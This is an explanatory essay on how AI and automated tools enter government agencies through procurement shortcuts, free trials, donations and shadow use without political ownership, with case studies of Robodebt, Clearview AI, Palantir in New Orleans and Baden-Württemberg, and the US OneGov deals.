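The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials gain little personally from a large budget. In his account, they want interesting work in small offices close to ministers and are glad to pass routine operations to separate agencies or contractors. Such an official would happily buy a tool that replaced 500 clerks, even if the budget shrank, and would like it even better if the supplier also managed the remaining clerks.

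James Q. Wilson argues in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads mostly want turf, meaning territory where no rival interferes, and will even turn down new tasks and money that would entangle them. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement.

These theories predict different responses when the centre of government offers every department a free shared AI service. Niskanen's official is lukewarm because the service adds nothing to the budget. Dunleavy's accepts it and turns to more interesting work. Wilson's declines it and buys a separate product, because accepting would let another department see the data and set the rules. A minister who wants departments to share systems would have to know which kind of official is in charge, because extra money would win over only Niskanen's.

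These officials choose whichever product brings them money, pleasant work or independence. That choice determines the effect on claimants, even if the officials have no opinion about whom the department should investigate.

### A model of directors and overseers

*AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) adds a politician to Niskanen's model of the official. The agency director gains from the organisation's size and good performance, and loses from costs and political trouble, which rises at an increasing rate as the agency uses more AI. One parameter sets how much AI counts towards size. It is zero if the people who set budgets look only at headcount, and buying AI then does nothing for the director's standing.

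The model's politician, called the overseer, moves first and sets a budget, minimum staffing levels and a ceiling on AI. The director then chooses within those limits. The overseer allows some AI only if the first unit's gain in service, minus its cost, exceeds the resistance and job anxiety it provokes. If the overseer values the better service at 10 and counts the cost as 3, resistance and job anxiety together must come to less than 7. The model implies that politicians will delay AI before elections and wherever unions are strong. In a longer version, an early failure reduces adoption for years because both sides learn from it.

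They compared the model with employment records for US federal agencies from early 2019 to late 2024. Each occupation has a fixed score for how many of its tasks AI could in principle affect, and an agency's exposure is the average score across its staff. When exposure rose by one standard deviation in a quarter, the share of routine jobs fell by about 1.4 percentage points and the share of expert jobs rose by about 1.5.

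Pieroni and Rossello Roig present these modest findings cautiously. Because the scores never change, an agency's exposure can change only when its mix of jobs does. An agency that replaced typists with lawyers could show the whole pattern without having any AI. The records also have no information on overseers or ceilings, so they can't show whether politicians set limits or whether directors kept to them.

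The model assumes that the overseeing politician knows about the AI and fixes a ceiling in advance, which are two of the four conditions. It also assumes that opposition depends on how much AI there is, whereas real opposition depends on how much people notice. The model therefore leaves out another option for the politician, which is to set no ceiling and ask no questions.

### Why a minister might prefer not to know

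Morris Fiorina argued in *Congress: Keystone of the Washington Establishment* (1977) that American legislators benefit from vague laws. They take credit for creating a programme, blame the agency when it annoys people, and then take credit again for helping voters who complain. Kent Weaver argued in "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians often put more effort into avoiding blame than into earning credit. Weaver later studied benefits that a formula raises as prices rise. Formulas like these and risk scores both spare politicians an annual vote on who gains and who loses.

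Suppose a minister who owns a fraud tool gets 5 units of credit for it, and 10 units of blame if it goes wrong. A minister who leaves it to officials gets 70% of the credit and 30% of the blame. If the chance of failure is 10%, the expected net credit is 4 units for owning the tool and 3.2 for delegating it. If the chance is 40%, it is 1 unit for owning and 2.3 for delegating. With these figures, the minister does better by delegating once the risk of failure passes about one in five. Elected politicians would then be least willing to own the tools most likely to hurt people.

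Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how officials avoid blame too, for instance by following a written protocol so that nobody can fault their judgement. Hood also doubts that delegation protects politicians from blame as well as they hope, since the public may still blame a minister who has already given up control.

Ministers who delegate a decision about AI can distance themselves further by not learning how the tool performs. A minister who learns that a tool wrongly flags twice as many foreign-born claimants as native-born ones must fix it, defend it or risk being exposed for doing neither. Officials can work out that an unbriefed minister avoids this problem, so they may stop the briefings without being told to.

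When something goes wrong, the number of people involved protects each of them. Dennis Thompson (1980) named this "the problem of many hands". He proposed asking whether each person's act or omission made a difference, and whether they knew, or should have known, what would follow. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone equally, because both let individuals escape responsibility. With an AI system, many people are involved, because the supplier's engineers contribute as well as the department's staff.

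### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of an automated system that ministers approved and few later took responsibility for. It used rule-based automation, not machine learning. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission into the scheme, and most of the facts below come from her overview, which the Tasmanian Times published in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

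Australian benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight. Robodebt instead took the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly across the year. A student who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would average A$500 a fortnight. The system would count that A$500 as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. Anyone who could not disprove this, which sometimes required payslips from five years earlier, received a debt and often a 10% penalty. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year by checking files and asking employers, whereas Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies.

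Officials in the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, came up with the averaging scheme in 2014. The government had made debt reduction a priority, and in January 2015 the new Social Services minister, Scott Morrison, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the legislation, and its in-house lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

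In February 2015 a written brief told Morrison and the Human Services minister, Marise Payne, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on the policy and the necessary legal changes. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. Cabinet's spending committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

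The Robodebt Royal Commission found that Morrison had failed in his ministerial responsibility by not asking why the legal position had reversed, which allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings completely (The New Daily, 2023). The Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had been knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet. She said the omission was an oversight, but the Commission thought such an oversight would be extraordinary for someone so senior (InQueensland, 2023).

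The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared both of them of corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately told Social Services officials that the revised plan would not use averaging, and had deleted the reference to it. Morrison's proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio in that budget. The ministers on the committee met for hours at a time over several weeks and worked mainly from summaries by the finance department. The investigators also thought a question from Morrison would have achieved little, because by late March the relevant officials had persuaded themselves that averaging was lawful and would probably have reassured him.

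The inquiries disagreed partly because they asked different questions. The Royal Commission judged whether Morrison did his job, while the anti-corruption body judged whether he acted dishonestly and accepted that a minister answers for a department's failures even when not personally at fault. A heavy workload is a fair excuse for missing a detail, but a weaker one here, because Morrison had signed a document saying the law had to change less than five weeks before he took one to Cabinet saying it did not. But if the investigators are right about the answer he would have received had he asked, even a diligent minister would have stayed misinformed. In that case, the people who understood averaging held real authority over the decision, regardless of who signed it.

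The excuses became harder to accept after the launch. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week, and by the new year the press was full of reports of false debts. The main body representing welfare charities wrote to Alan Tudge, then the Human Services minister, in December 2016 to explain why averaging went wrong. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but ministers defended it. The Commission found that Tudge abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Tudge told the inquiry that he had tried to improve the scheme but had no authority to overturn a Cabinet decision (The New Daily, 2023). Christian Porter, the Social Services minister, did not ask for the legal advice. The Commission thought the scheme would probably have ended if he had asked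 promptly.

Officials made it easier for ministers to believe that Robodebt was lawful. Anti-corruption investigators found that in 2017 Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. In April that year the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers quoted the report for the next two years. An outside law firm's draft advice in 2018 contradicted the report, and nobody had the draft finalised. Mulgan (2024) argues in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* that officials' failure to warn ministers gave them licence to maintain that the scheme was lawful.

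Australia's Robodebt scheme ended in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, had rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. The minister at the time, Stuart Robert, had cited accuracy figures that he knew could not be right, according to a finding that a minister in the next government read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion.

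| Office-holder | Knew | Approved | Could reverse | Had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison, 2015 | Officials told him in February that the law must change, and in March that it need not | Yes | Yes, by withdrawing it | Yes |
| Cabinet committee, 2015 | The savings, but not the averaging or the legal doubt | Yes | Yes | Yes, collectively |
| Tudge, 2016–17 | The errors and hardship | Inherited it and defended it | Only through Cabinet, he said | Yes |
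| Porter, 2017 | The complaints, but he did not ask for the legal advice | Inherited it and defended it | Probably, by asking | Yes |
| Robert, 2019 | Eventually, the Solicitor-General's advice | Inherited it and defended it | Yes, and he did | Yes |

Robodebt had far more political approval than an office software renewal or a change to a risk score. It appeared in the national budget, and ministers boasted about it. But they approved a savings figure and a description that left out how the system worked. While the scheme ran, no one met all four conditions at once. Morrison, who had seen the original warning, moved to another post in 2015 and became prime minister in 2018. The ministers who inherited the scheme saw the harm, but each could say that someone else had approved it.

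### Telling drift, consent and delegation apart

A minister's silence can mean that officials acted independently, that the minister quietly agreed, or that the minister deliberately delegated the decision. Evidence can often show which explanation is correct.

The most useful evidence is a statement, made before the agency acted, of what the politician wanted. Cannon had made a speech, so Pinchot clearly defied him. Most AI purchases have no such statement, and without one, a claim that the agency drifted from the politician's wishes is close to guesswork. If a minister deliberately delegated the decision, there should be a document that names the use. A rule that lets a director spend up to £1 million is weak evidence that the minister wanted software to rank claimants.

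A politician's reaction to learning of the decision can also indicate whether officials ignored their wishes or had their tacit agreement. Politicians who were ignored usually protest, even if a divided legislature or an expensive contract prevents any correction. Those who tacitly agreed tend to call the decision an operational matter, or to prefer the next briefing by telephone rather than in writing. Taking credit also suggests tacit agreement, because a minister who announces the savings can hardly disown the system that produces them.

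Concealment is harder to interpret. Officials who hide something from a minister probably expect the minister to object, which suggests drift. But they may also be protecting a minister who has made clear that bad news is unwelcome. It helps to find out whether the minister's office discouraged the information, and whether officials also hid it from other departments.

By these tests, Robodebt was a mix of delegation, drift and consent that changed over time. Cabinet deliberately delegated the recovery of overpaid benefits. The unlawful averaging was drift, because Withnell misled the department that would have objected. From early 2017 ministers knew that the system was producing false debts and chose to defend it, so they consented fairly openly. They could still rely on the Ombudsman's report on the legal question, although a minister who had asked for all the earlier advice would have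 seen the problem.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs legislation to be lawful, and that any legal advice on that question go to Cabinet with it. The prime minister's department told the anti-corruption investigators in February 2026 that these changes were in place. A future minister will find it harder to claim that nobody raised the legal question. But the rule covers only proposals that go to Cabinet, and a department can start using a new AI tool, or change the settings of an old one, without going to Cabinet.

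## How AI tools enter agencies without a political decision

Robodebt went to Cabinet because it was a budget measure. Most software never reaches Cabinet. Officials buy it under the same purchasing rules that cover pencils and school buses, and those rules include quick routes for small or simple purchases. Many AI tools cost little or nothing, so they easily qualify for these routes.

### The full procedure and the ways round it

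For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and a few in purchasing. The researchers asked interviewees to walk through an example AI purchase, and compared the answers with the cities' purchasing handbooks and contract templates. All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, for jobs such as reading licence plates, detecting gunshots and answering residents' questions. Five could not build their own.

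When a city buys through open competition, a department first decides what it needs. The city then publishes a request for proposals, a panel scores the bids, lawyers negotiate a contract with the winner, and staff oversee the supplier's work. In one city, ten evaluators each scored every bid from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to pick three companies for a live demonstration. Some cities also require the elected council to approve every contract. The process is slow, but it gives purchasing staff, IT specialists, lawyers and sometimes councillors a reason to ask what the system does.

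Small purchases, free subscriptions and donations usually skip both competitive bidding and negotiation, as do many orders placed under another government's contract. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI in these ways. They interviewed well-placed staff but did not count purchases, so "most" reflects the staff's impressions. The claim is quite plausible, though, if every free chatbot account counts as an acquisition.

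A review by the IT department could catch what the purchasing department misses. In one large city, anyone in any department who wants new software has to request such a review. In another, the police and the schools could buy software without consulting IT, because the city had always let departments run their own affairs. Even the people in charge of AI may not know what AI their city has bought. One interviewee believed their city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues said it had.

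The sample has limits. The researchers started with contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in others, and seven of the eight cities they invited took part. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, far more than most American local governments serve. Cities that agree to discuss their purchases with academics are probably also more careful than average, so the gaps may be wider elsewhere. The researchers did not interview councillors, so the evidence about what politicians knew is second-hand.

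### Purchases under a cost threshold

An employee can buy something below the cost threshold with a government card, without competition or central review. The threshold varies by city, and for most US federal purchases it has been $15,000 since October 2025. The employee accepts the supplier's standard terms, so nobody negotiates over what happens to the data. A purchasing director told Johnson and colleagues that the thresholds exist to "triage risk", on the assumption that the most expensive projects are the riskiest.

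The assumption that low-cost purchases need little oversight works well for furniture, but less well for AI tools. Suppose a child welfare worker pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses it to summarise 30 case files a week. In a year, it would summarise about 1,500 files for $240, or 16 cents per file.

The clerk who checks the card statements might notice the purchase of an AI tool, but would see only a company's name and a small sum. An IT director in one large city said the department had trouble learning about such purchases beforehand. An employee there had used a free transcription tool whose supplier could have kept residents' information to improve its models. Another city avoids the problem by centrally reviewing anything that involves an outside company, including gifts.

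### Free trials

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells software that compares a photograph of a face with billions of pictures that it copied from Facebook, Instagram and other websites without permission. In 2021 BuzzFeed News analysed leaked data on searches run between 2018 and February 2020. The data listed almost 340,000 searches by users at 1,803 publicly funded agencies in the United States, most of which had never bought anything from the company.

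For a time, almost any police officer with an official email address could sign up for Clearview. The company emailed officers directly, offered most of them 30 days of unlimited searches, told them to "run wild" and encouraged them to test the software on friends and relatives. It hoped that officers would then press their departments to pay for it, as office workers had done with Slack and Dropbox. Until March 2020, officers did not need a superior's approval, so signing up bypassed every check the department had, including the chief's judgement.

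When BuzzFeed News contacted all the agencies, 337 confirmed that employees had tried or used the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not answer. Officials at 34 organisations said they had found staff using it without approval. Another 69 first denied any use, then looked again and found that their employees had used it. If those 69 are among the 337 that confirmed use, at least 279 agencies first denied it, and about a quarter of them were wrong.

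A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that his officers "can't sign up for something like that on their own", then discovered that some had signed up for Clearview and used it to investigate threats against schools. In Tacoma, Washington, one officer ran nearly 800 searches during a year-long trial. A police spokesperson in Vallejo, California, denied that the department used Clearview, then wrote back about two hours later to say that staff had tried it, Open Vallejo reported. These officials had no record to consult, and they do not seem to have been lying, since they could easily have said nothing.

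The data came from an anonymous source, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the figures. The 340,000 searches include demonstrations at trade shows and officers looking up their colleagues, so not all of them were part of investigations. Some denials may also be correct. The sheriff's office in Bergen County, New Jersey, denied any use, but the data showed more than 7,800 searches there, so either the denial or the data must be wrong.

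Commanders could have noticed officers using Clearview by checking which websites they visited. Suspects also had reason to object, but they often had no way of knowing that police had used it. In 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a colleague in Florida whether to name Clearview in reports. The colleague replied that it was fine to "keep it general" and mention investigative techniques. A lawyer for a protester arrested in Miami learned from a local television report that police had used the software to identify his client.

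The clearest clash with elected politicians was in Alameda, California, where the city council voted in December 2019 to ban facial recognition. Police officers kept using Clearview until at least February 2020 without the council's knowledge. This counts as drift because the council had already stated its position. There was no purchase that the council could have refused.

Canada's national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, used Clearview through both paid licences and free trials. It denied this at first, even to the federal privacy commissioner, but admitted it in early 2020 after the company's client list leaked. The commissioner reported in 2021 that the force had broken the Privacy Act by collecting personal information that the company had gathered unlawfully. He also found that the force could not account for most of its searches. The police disputed his reading of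 the law but agreed to set up better checks on new technology. The force had evidently not examined the tool even when it paid for licences.

### Donations

In 2018 the public learned that police in New Orleans had been using software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, to predict where crime would happen and decide where to send officers. Palantir had donated the software, so it did not trigger the usual requirement for debate and approval by the city council, as Johnson, Silva and Heidari explain in *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (2025). Council members and key officials did not know about the partnership, and they could not have found it in the city's spending records because there was no payment.

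However, the donation came through Mayor Mitch Landrieu's programme against violent crime, so an elected politician was involved. New Orleans gives its mayor a lot of power, and one could argue that he was entitled to accept a gift for the police, but the council, which is there to question the mayor, could not question an arrangement it had never heard of.

### Orders from another government's contract

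A city can often join a contract that another government has already negotiated, which Americans call "piggybacking". The purchasing officer skips competitive bidding and often negotiation, so any terms for AI that the city has written since that contract was negotiated do not apply. The police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg obtained Palantir's software this way, through a Bavarian contract.

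This can benefit a small town, because a larger government may have negotiated a better price and terms than the town could. Lawyers and perhaps politicians there have already examined the contract, but for their own purposes. A city that approved gunshot sensors for a few streets has not considered whether a town of 20,000 people needs them. Piggybacking also means there is no losing bidder, one of the few outsiders likely to complain.

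### AI features in software that the agency already owns

Sometimes a supplier adds AI on its own to a product that an agency already uses. The agency buys nothing, so no purchasing check applies. The IT staff who manage the software are the most likely to notice the change, if they read the supplier's announcements. Caseworkers may notice a new button.

Agencies that notice a new AI feature in their software cannot always turn it off. Six of the 19 people whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed described struggling to disable AI features in software that their city could not easily do without, and two said that suppliers had refused to let the city opt out of new features. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but a city can hardly give up its payroll or email system over a feature.

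The usual complaint about unaccountable officials doesn't fit this case very well, because the officials may dislike the change as much as the council would. Their contract doesn't require the supplier to ask first, and they signed it before they knew they would need that requirement.

### Pilots that become permanent

A pilot lets an agency try an AI tool before deciding whether to keep it. The official who starts one needs permission only for a trial, and the tool may stay afterward because nobody switches it off. In that case, the agency never compares it with other products, as a full purchase would require. Budget staff are the most likely to notice, but perhaps only when the price goes up.

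The largest recent example covers most of the US federal government. The General Services Administration negotiates purchases for federal agencies, and its OneGov programme is meant to buy software more cheaply. In August 2025 OpenAI offered each agency ChatGPT for $1 for a year, and Anthropic offered its Claude models for $1, according to Constellation Research's *LLMs on sale* (2025). Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini.

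By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under GSA's OneGov deals, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million government staff, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). That averages about 28,000 people per order. GSA said it made the deals because agencies wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition".

The cheap offers began to run out in the autumn of 2026:

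- **OpenAI** replaced the $1 price with a 50% discount on usage charges, for 27 months from October 2026 and with no minimum order, as GSA (2026) announced.
- **Anthropic** extended its offer by a month and then agreed to a 40% discount on usage charges, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.
- **Google** kept the 47-cent price and extended it twice, most recently to 28 February 2027, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

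Charging by use makes the cost harder to predict. Suppose an agency of 10,000 people paid $1 for an AI tool last year. This year 9,500 of them use it lightly, at $2 a month each, and 500 use it heavily, at $200 a month each. The bill is $119,000 a month, or about $1.4 million a year. The heavy users account for 84% of it. Unless the agency sets a cap, its spending depends on thousands of small choices by staff. Nobody has to decide to spend $1.4 million, so there may be nothing for a political appointee to approve.

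Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, had argued in a paper that agencies would have less bargaining power once their staff relied on the products, and said in a university webinar that most people stay with the tool they have because switching is such a pain, as FedScoop reported. The renewals partly support her. Two of the three suppliers now charge by use, and an agency that wanted to stop would have to take a tool away from people who work with it daily. Still, agencies are in a better position than most customers after a free trial, because they got substantial discounts without committing to any spending and three large suppliers compete for their business.

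GSA says that OneGov's AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion. The figure presumably comes from comparing what agencies paid with the normal price of the same access. Many agencies would never have bought ChatGPT for their whole staff at that price, so the real saving is probably much smaller.

GSA set up OneGov in response to an executive order from President Trump, and it presents the deals as part of the White House's plan for AI. Politicians openly chose fast adoption, but they did not decide what 3.4 million people would do with the tools, such as whether a benefits officer may use one to summarise an appeal.

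### Staff who use public chatbots on their own

An employee who opens a free chatbot on a phone or an office computer skips all the checks. IT staff could notice from network records if the employee uses an office device, but otherwise only the employee knows.

In 2024, the information regulator in Victoria, Australia, investigated a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help write a report for a court. The regulator found that the text played down the risk to the child, and ordered the department to block such tools. Neither the court nor the minister could tell from the report that a chatbot had helped write it.

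Surveys suggest that unapproved use is common, but nearly all of them come from companies with something to sell or groups that represent members. The most direct figure is from a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey of professionals, which found that about 27% of those in government used AI tools that their organisation had not approved, compared with 34% across all industries. The true share may be higher because some people will not admit in a survey to breaking a rule.

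Other surveys have measured something close to unapproved use but not quite the same:

| Survey | Who answered | Finding | Why it isn't a measure of unapproved use |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, 2025 | Canadian public servants who use AI at work | Half rely on publicly available tools | Some employers allow them |
| New Zealand's Public Service Association | 900 members of the union | 94% said they had started using AI on their own initiative | Staff can choose a tool that their employer has approved |
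| Public First, 2026 | 3,335 public servants in ten countries | Over 70% use AI | The figure includes approved tools |

KPMG (2025) published the Canadian figures, the NZ Herald reported those from New Zealand, and ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, released the ten-country survey, which Google sponsored. Rodriguez Müller and Amaral-Garcia, European Commission researchers without a commercial interest, support these findings. They surveyed public managers in seven EU countries and describe many employees as adopting generative AI in an ad hoc or "shadow" way that can bypass the organisation.

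Many of these employees may not know they are breaking a rule. In a Hoover Institution survey of public-sector workers, 51% did not know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI, and in the New Zealand survey 58% said nobody had told them what information not to upload. Others have no approved tool. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* cites an EY survey in which 59% of state and local government staff said their agency provided an AI tool, compared with 72% of federal staff. Forrester adds that people use unapproved tools even where approved ones exist, so providing one will only reduce the problem.

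### Who owned these decisions

The four conditions of political ownership separate these cases better than the price or the purchasing route does:

| Case | Knew | Approved | Can reverse | Must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview in Alameda: the council | No | No, it had voted for a ban | Yes, once journalists had told it | Yes |
| Palantir in New Orleans: the mayor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
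| Palantir in New Orleans: the council | No | No | Not without knowing | Yes, for overseeing the police |
| Near-free federal offers: the President and agency heads | The offers, but few of the uses | Fast adoption in general | Yes, with disruption | Yes |
| A caseworker's own chatbot: the minister | No | No | Only in part, since a ban is hard to enforce | Yes |

New Orleans differs from the other cases because one elected politician had full responsibility for the decision, while the others had none. This meets a standard that requires only one elected official to be in charge, but most residents who objected in 2018 would have wanted more than that.

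### The case for the short routes

Johnson and colleagues report that city employees often find open competitions inefficient and cumbersome. Their complaint is reasonable, because AI changes so quickly that a city that spends a year on a competition may end up with an outdated product. A cheap experiment also loses little money if it fails, and one of the seven cities ran a generative AI pilot for $5.

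Short routes can also give officials better information than the full procedure does. In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, staff often had to sign a contract before they could use a system, and three interviewees regretted a contract after problems appeared. Clearview's free trials let police departments test the software before signing one. A police chief in North Carolina searched for two people he knew, got no matches and decided that the software did not work as advertised. In Leawood, Kansas, two officers ran 50 searches between them before the department decided not to buy. Not buying saved both towns money and probably spared some residents from false matches.

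The full procedure is also less thorough than it looks. The Federation of American Scientists analysed thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were standard boilerplate, while 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. Asking suppliers more questions does not necessarily help. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a 23-question form that hundreds of American suppliers have filled in for state and local governments. It draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 suppliers and officials. Suppliers often treated the form as marketing, and their answers often lacked the detail officials needed to judge the system.

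These are good arguments for letting staff test tools, but weaker ones for letting staff use an untested tool on the public. The North Carolina chief tried Clearview on his own photographs, and nobody's liberty depended on the result. The Tacoma officer ran nearly 800 searches "in an investigative capacity". Both had free trials from Clearview, and neither the company nor their departments had a rule marking where testing ended and police work began.

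Some cities have found out which AI tools their staff use while still letting them get new ones quickly. Three of the seven cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues had set up an AI review outside the purchasing procedure, so it could also cover free and cheap tools. Staff described the tool they wanted, and a specialist assessed the risk. One reviewer said that a low-risk request could be approved by the next day. The reviews worked best in a city that made staff request all software through one online system, which few of the others had. In some cities the reviewers could only advise, and purchases often went ahead even when the supplier failed to meet the city's standards.

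## How a signed contract limits later political choice

A reviewer who objects before a purchase can still stop it. Once an agency has signed the contract, the state owes the money whether or not anyone uses the system. Staff may already be learning it, and technicians may be copying records into it. Cancelling can then do more harm than continuing, so even a politician who would have rejected the system at the start may vote to keep it. Economists call this commitment, and it makes a later vote poor evidence of whether politicians wanted the system in the first place.

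Suppose a police system costs €25 million, and a member of parliament thinks it is worth €10 million to the public, after allowing for everything she dislikes about it. If parliament votes before the police sign the contract, she votes no, because the system costs €15 million more than she thinks it is worth. If parliament votes afterwards, the state has to pay the €25 million either way, so she votes yes to get the €10 million benefit, although her opinion of the system hasn't changed. Her second vote is sensible because she still expects the system to benefit the public, whereas keeping a harmful system because of the money already spent on it would be the sunk cost fallacy.

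The more a state uses a product, the more it costs to switch to another. If a rival product is worth €4 million more than the current one, but moving the records and retraining the staff would cost €6 million, the state is better off keeping the worse product. This is supplier lock-in, and a supplier that knows the state is locked in can charge more at renewal.

The police of Baden-Württemberg, a German state of about 11 million people, ordered Palantir's Gotham software before they had the legal power to use it. Gotham searches across unconnected police databases and links people, phone numbers, vehicles and places. The state's interior ministry says this version cannot use AI, but the police could have acquired an AI system in the same way.

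### From a cabinet decision to a signature

In 2021 Bavaria ran a Europe-wide competition for such software on behalf of a joint programme to modernise German police IT. According to an interior ministry reply printed in the Baden-Württemberg state parliament's *Palantir Gotham* (2025), only Palantir offered a finished product that met the requirements. In March 2022 Bavaria signed a framework contract that let every German state order at fixed fees. The fees would rise steeply for orders from 21 March 2025 onwards.

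Baden-Württemberg had told the joint programme that it needed an analysis platform. The ministry later doubted whether the state could still hold its own competition, because Bavaria had already held one that covered this need. The state may therefore have narrowed its options years before it ordered anything. In a debate recorded in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Plenarprotokoll 18 / 10* (2026), Daniel Lindenschmid, a member of the far-right AfD, recalled that the interior minister, Thomas Strobl, had told him in July 2021 that the state had no plans to use Palantir. The state could have asked for a platform without planning to use Palantir, because Bavaria's competition was open to any product.

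The ministry described the purchase in another reply, printed in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Verwendung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* (2025). On 23 September 2024 the cabinet, a coalition of Greens and Christian Democrats (CDU), adopted a security package that included a platform for searching and analysing police data. On 18 October the police headquarters, which is part of the interior ministry, wrote to the agency that runs the police's technology and purchasing, telling it to use Bavaria's framework contract.

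That letter probably mattered more than the cabinet's decision. According to the ministry, the cabinet had called for a platform, but Bavaria's contract had only one supplier, Palantir, so officials in effect chose the company when they named the contract.

From November the agency asked the police in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia about their experience, and on 29 January 2025 it held the decisive meeting with Palantir. The two sides had little to negotiate because Bavaria had already fixed the contract's length, price and termination conditions. Bavarian officials had therefore settled in 2022 how easily a government in Stuttgart could leave the contract. The ministry cleared the order on 18 February, and the agency's president signed on 20 March, one day before the price rise, for about €25 million over five years.

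Thomas Berger, a police president, defended the timing at a parliamentary hearing in October 2025, transcribed in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses des Inneren, für Digitalisierung und Kommunen* (2025). The price would have doubled, he said, so officials had to weigh the time that politicians needed against a risk of almost €25 million. (He gave the deadline as March 2026, apparently by mistake.)

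His argument amounts to a bet that parliament would pass the necessary law. Signing early cost €25 million either way. Waiting would have cost nothing if parliament refused and €50 million if it agreed, so signing was cheaper on average if the chance of agreement was above one half. The coalition already agreed that the police needed such a tool, so the bet was reasonable. But the argument leaves out a third outcome, in which parliament allowed data analysis and the state then bought a different product. By signing, the officials also made agreement more likely, because a refusal would now waste €25 million.

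### What the interior minister knew

Nobody disputes that the ministry approved the order, but Strobl's own role is disputed. Nicolas Fink, a member of parliament for the opposition Social Democrats (SPD), told a demonstration in October 2025 that Strobl had said in interviews after the contract was signed that he did not know how far the purchase had got. Fink said Strobl had either lied or not been informed, and that both would be scandalous. This account comes from IMI, an anti-militarist campaign group, which also writes that a state secretary in the ministry made the deal. That conflicts with the ministry's statement that the agency's president signed it.

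Some Greens had the same suspicion. In a motion for the party conference, a local branch said it was astonished that a police headquarters could place a €25 million order, apparently without informing the government or the minister (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen Baden-Württemberg, *Kein Einsatz von Palantir Software*, 2025).

The ministry replied that the negotiations carried out the cabinet's decision. This answers the charge that the police acted alone, but not the question about Strobl. The liberal FDP had asked in writing who was responsible for each key decision and when they took it. The ministry answered that the agency's president was responsible for the signature and "the ministry" for the clearance. Strobl signed this reply, so he has at least taken formal responsibility for it.

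A more ordinary explanation than either of Fink's is that Strobl knew about the plan but not that the agency had already signed. That is quite possible in a large ministry, though a little surprising for a contract likely to split the coalition. If so, he approved the purchase in general but missed the last day he could have stopped it for free.

### A law for software already ordered

Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled in 2023 that police need a specific statute for this kind of analysis, and Baden-Württemberg had none when the agency signed the contract. The Greens objected to the supplier, and the coalition argued for months. It settled the matter in July 2025, when the CDU accepted the Greens' condition, a bill enlarging the Black Forest National Park, according to heise online's *Baden-Württemberg police may be allowed to use Palantir software temporarily*.

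On 29 July the cabinet sent a draft police law out for consultation. It also ruled out Palantir's AI products and decided not to use the state's options to extend the contract by up to four years. The parties in parliament received the draft the next day, more than four months after the contract was signed.

Members of parliament had to judge the draft without seeing the contract, which the ministry refused to show them even as a classified document. The ministry argued that criminals could learn police methods from it and competitors could learn Palantir's secrets, and that blacking out the sensitive parts would leave nothing useful. The state had also promised Palantir confidentiality. Some of this is persuasive, since the contract describes how detectives would use the software. It is harder to see why a closed committee could not read the termination clause, which members most needed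 to know what would follow from rejecting the draft.

At the hearing, the SPD's Sascha Binder asked what part parliament had played in the order. He asked whether the government had assumed that parliament would go along with it, or that parliament would go along more easily once money had been spent that would otherwise be wasted. Berger replied that the government had set aside considerable sums for this in the 2025–26 budget. He added that, as a city councillor, he had often seen officials prepare a project before the council voted on it, though he did not offer this as an excuse.

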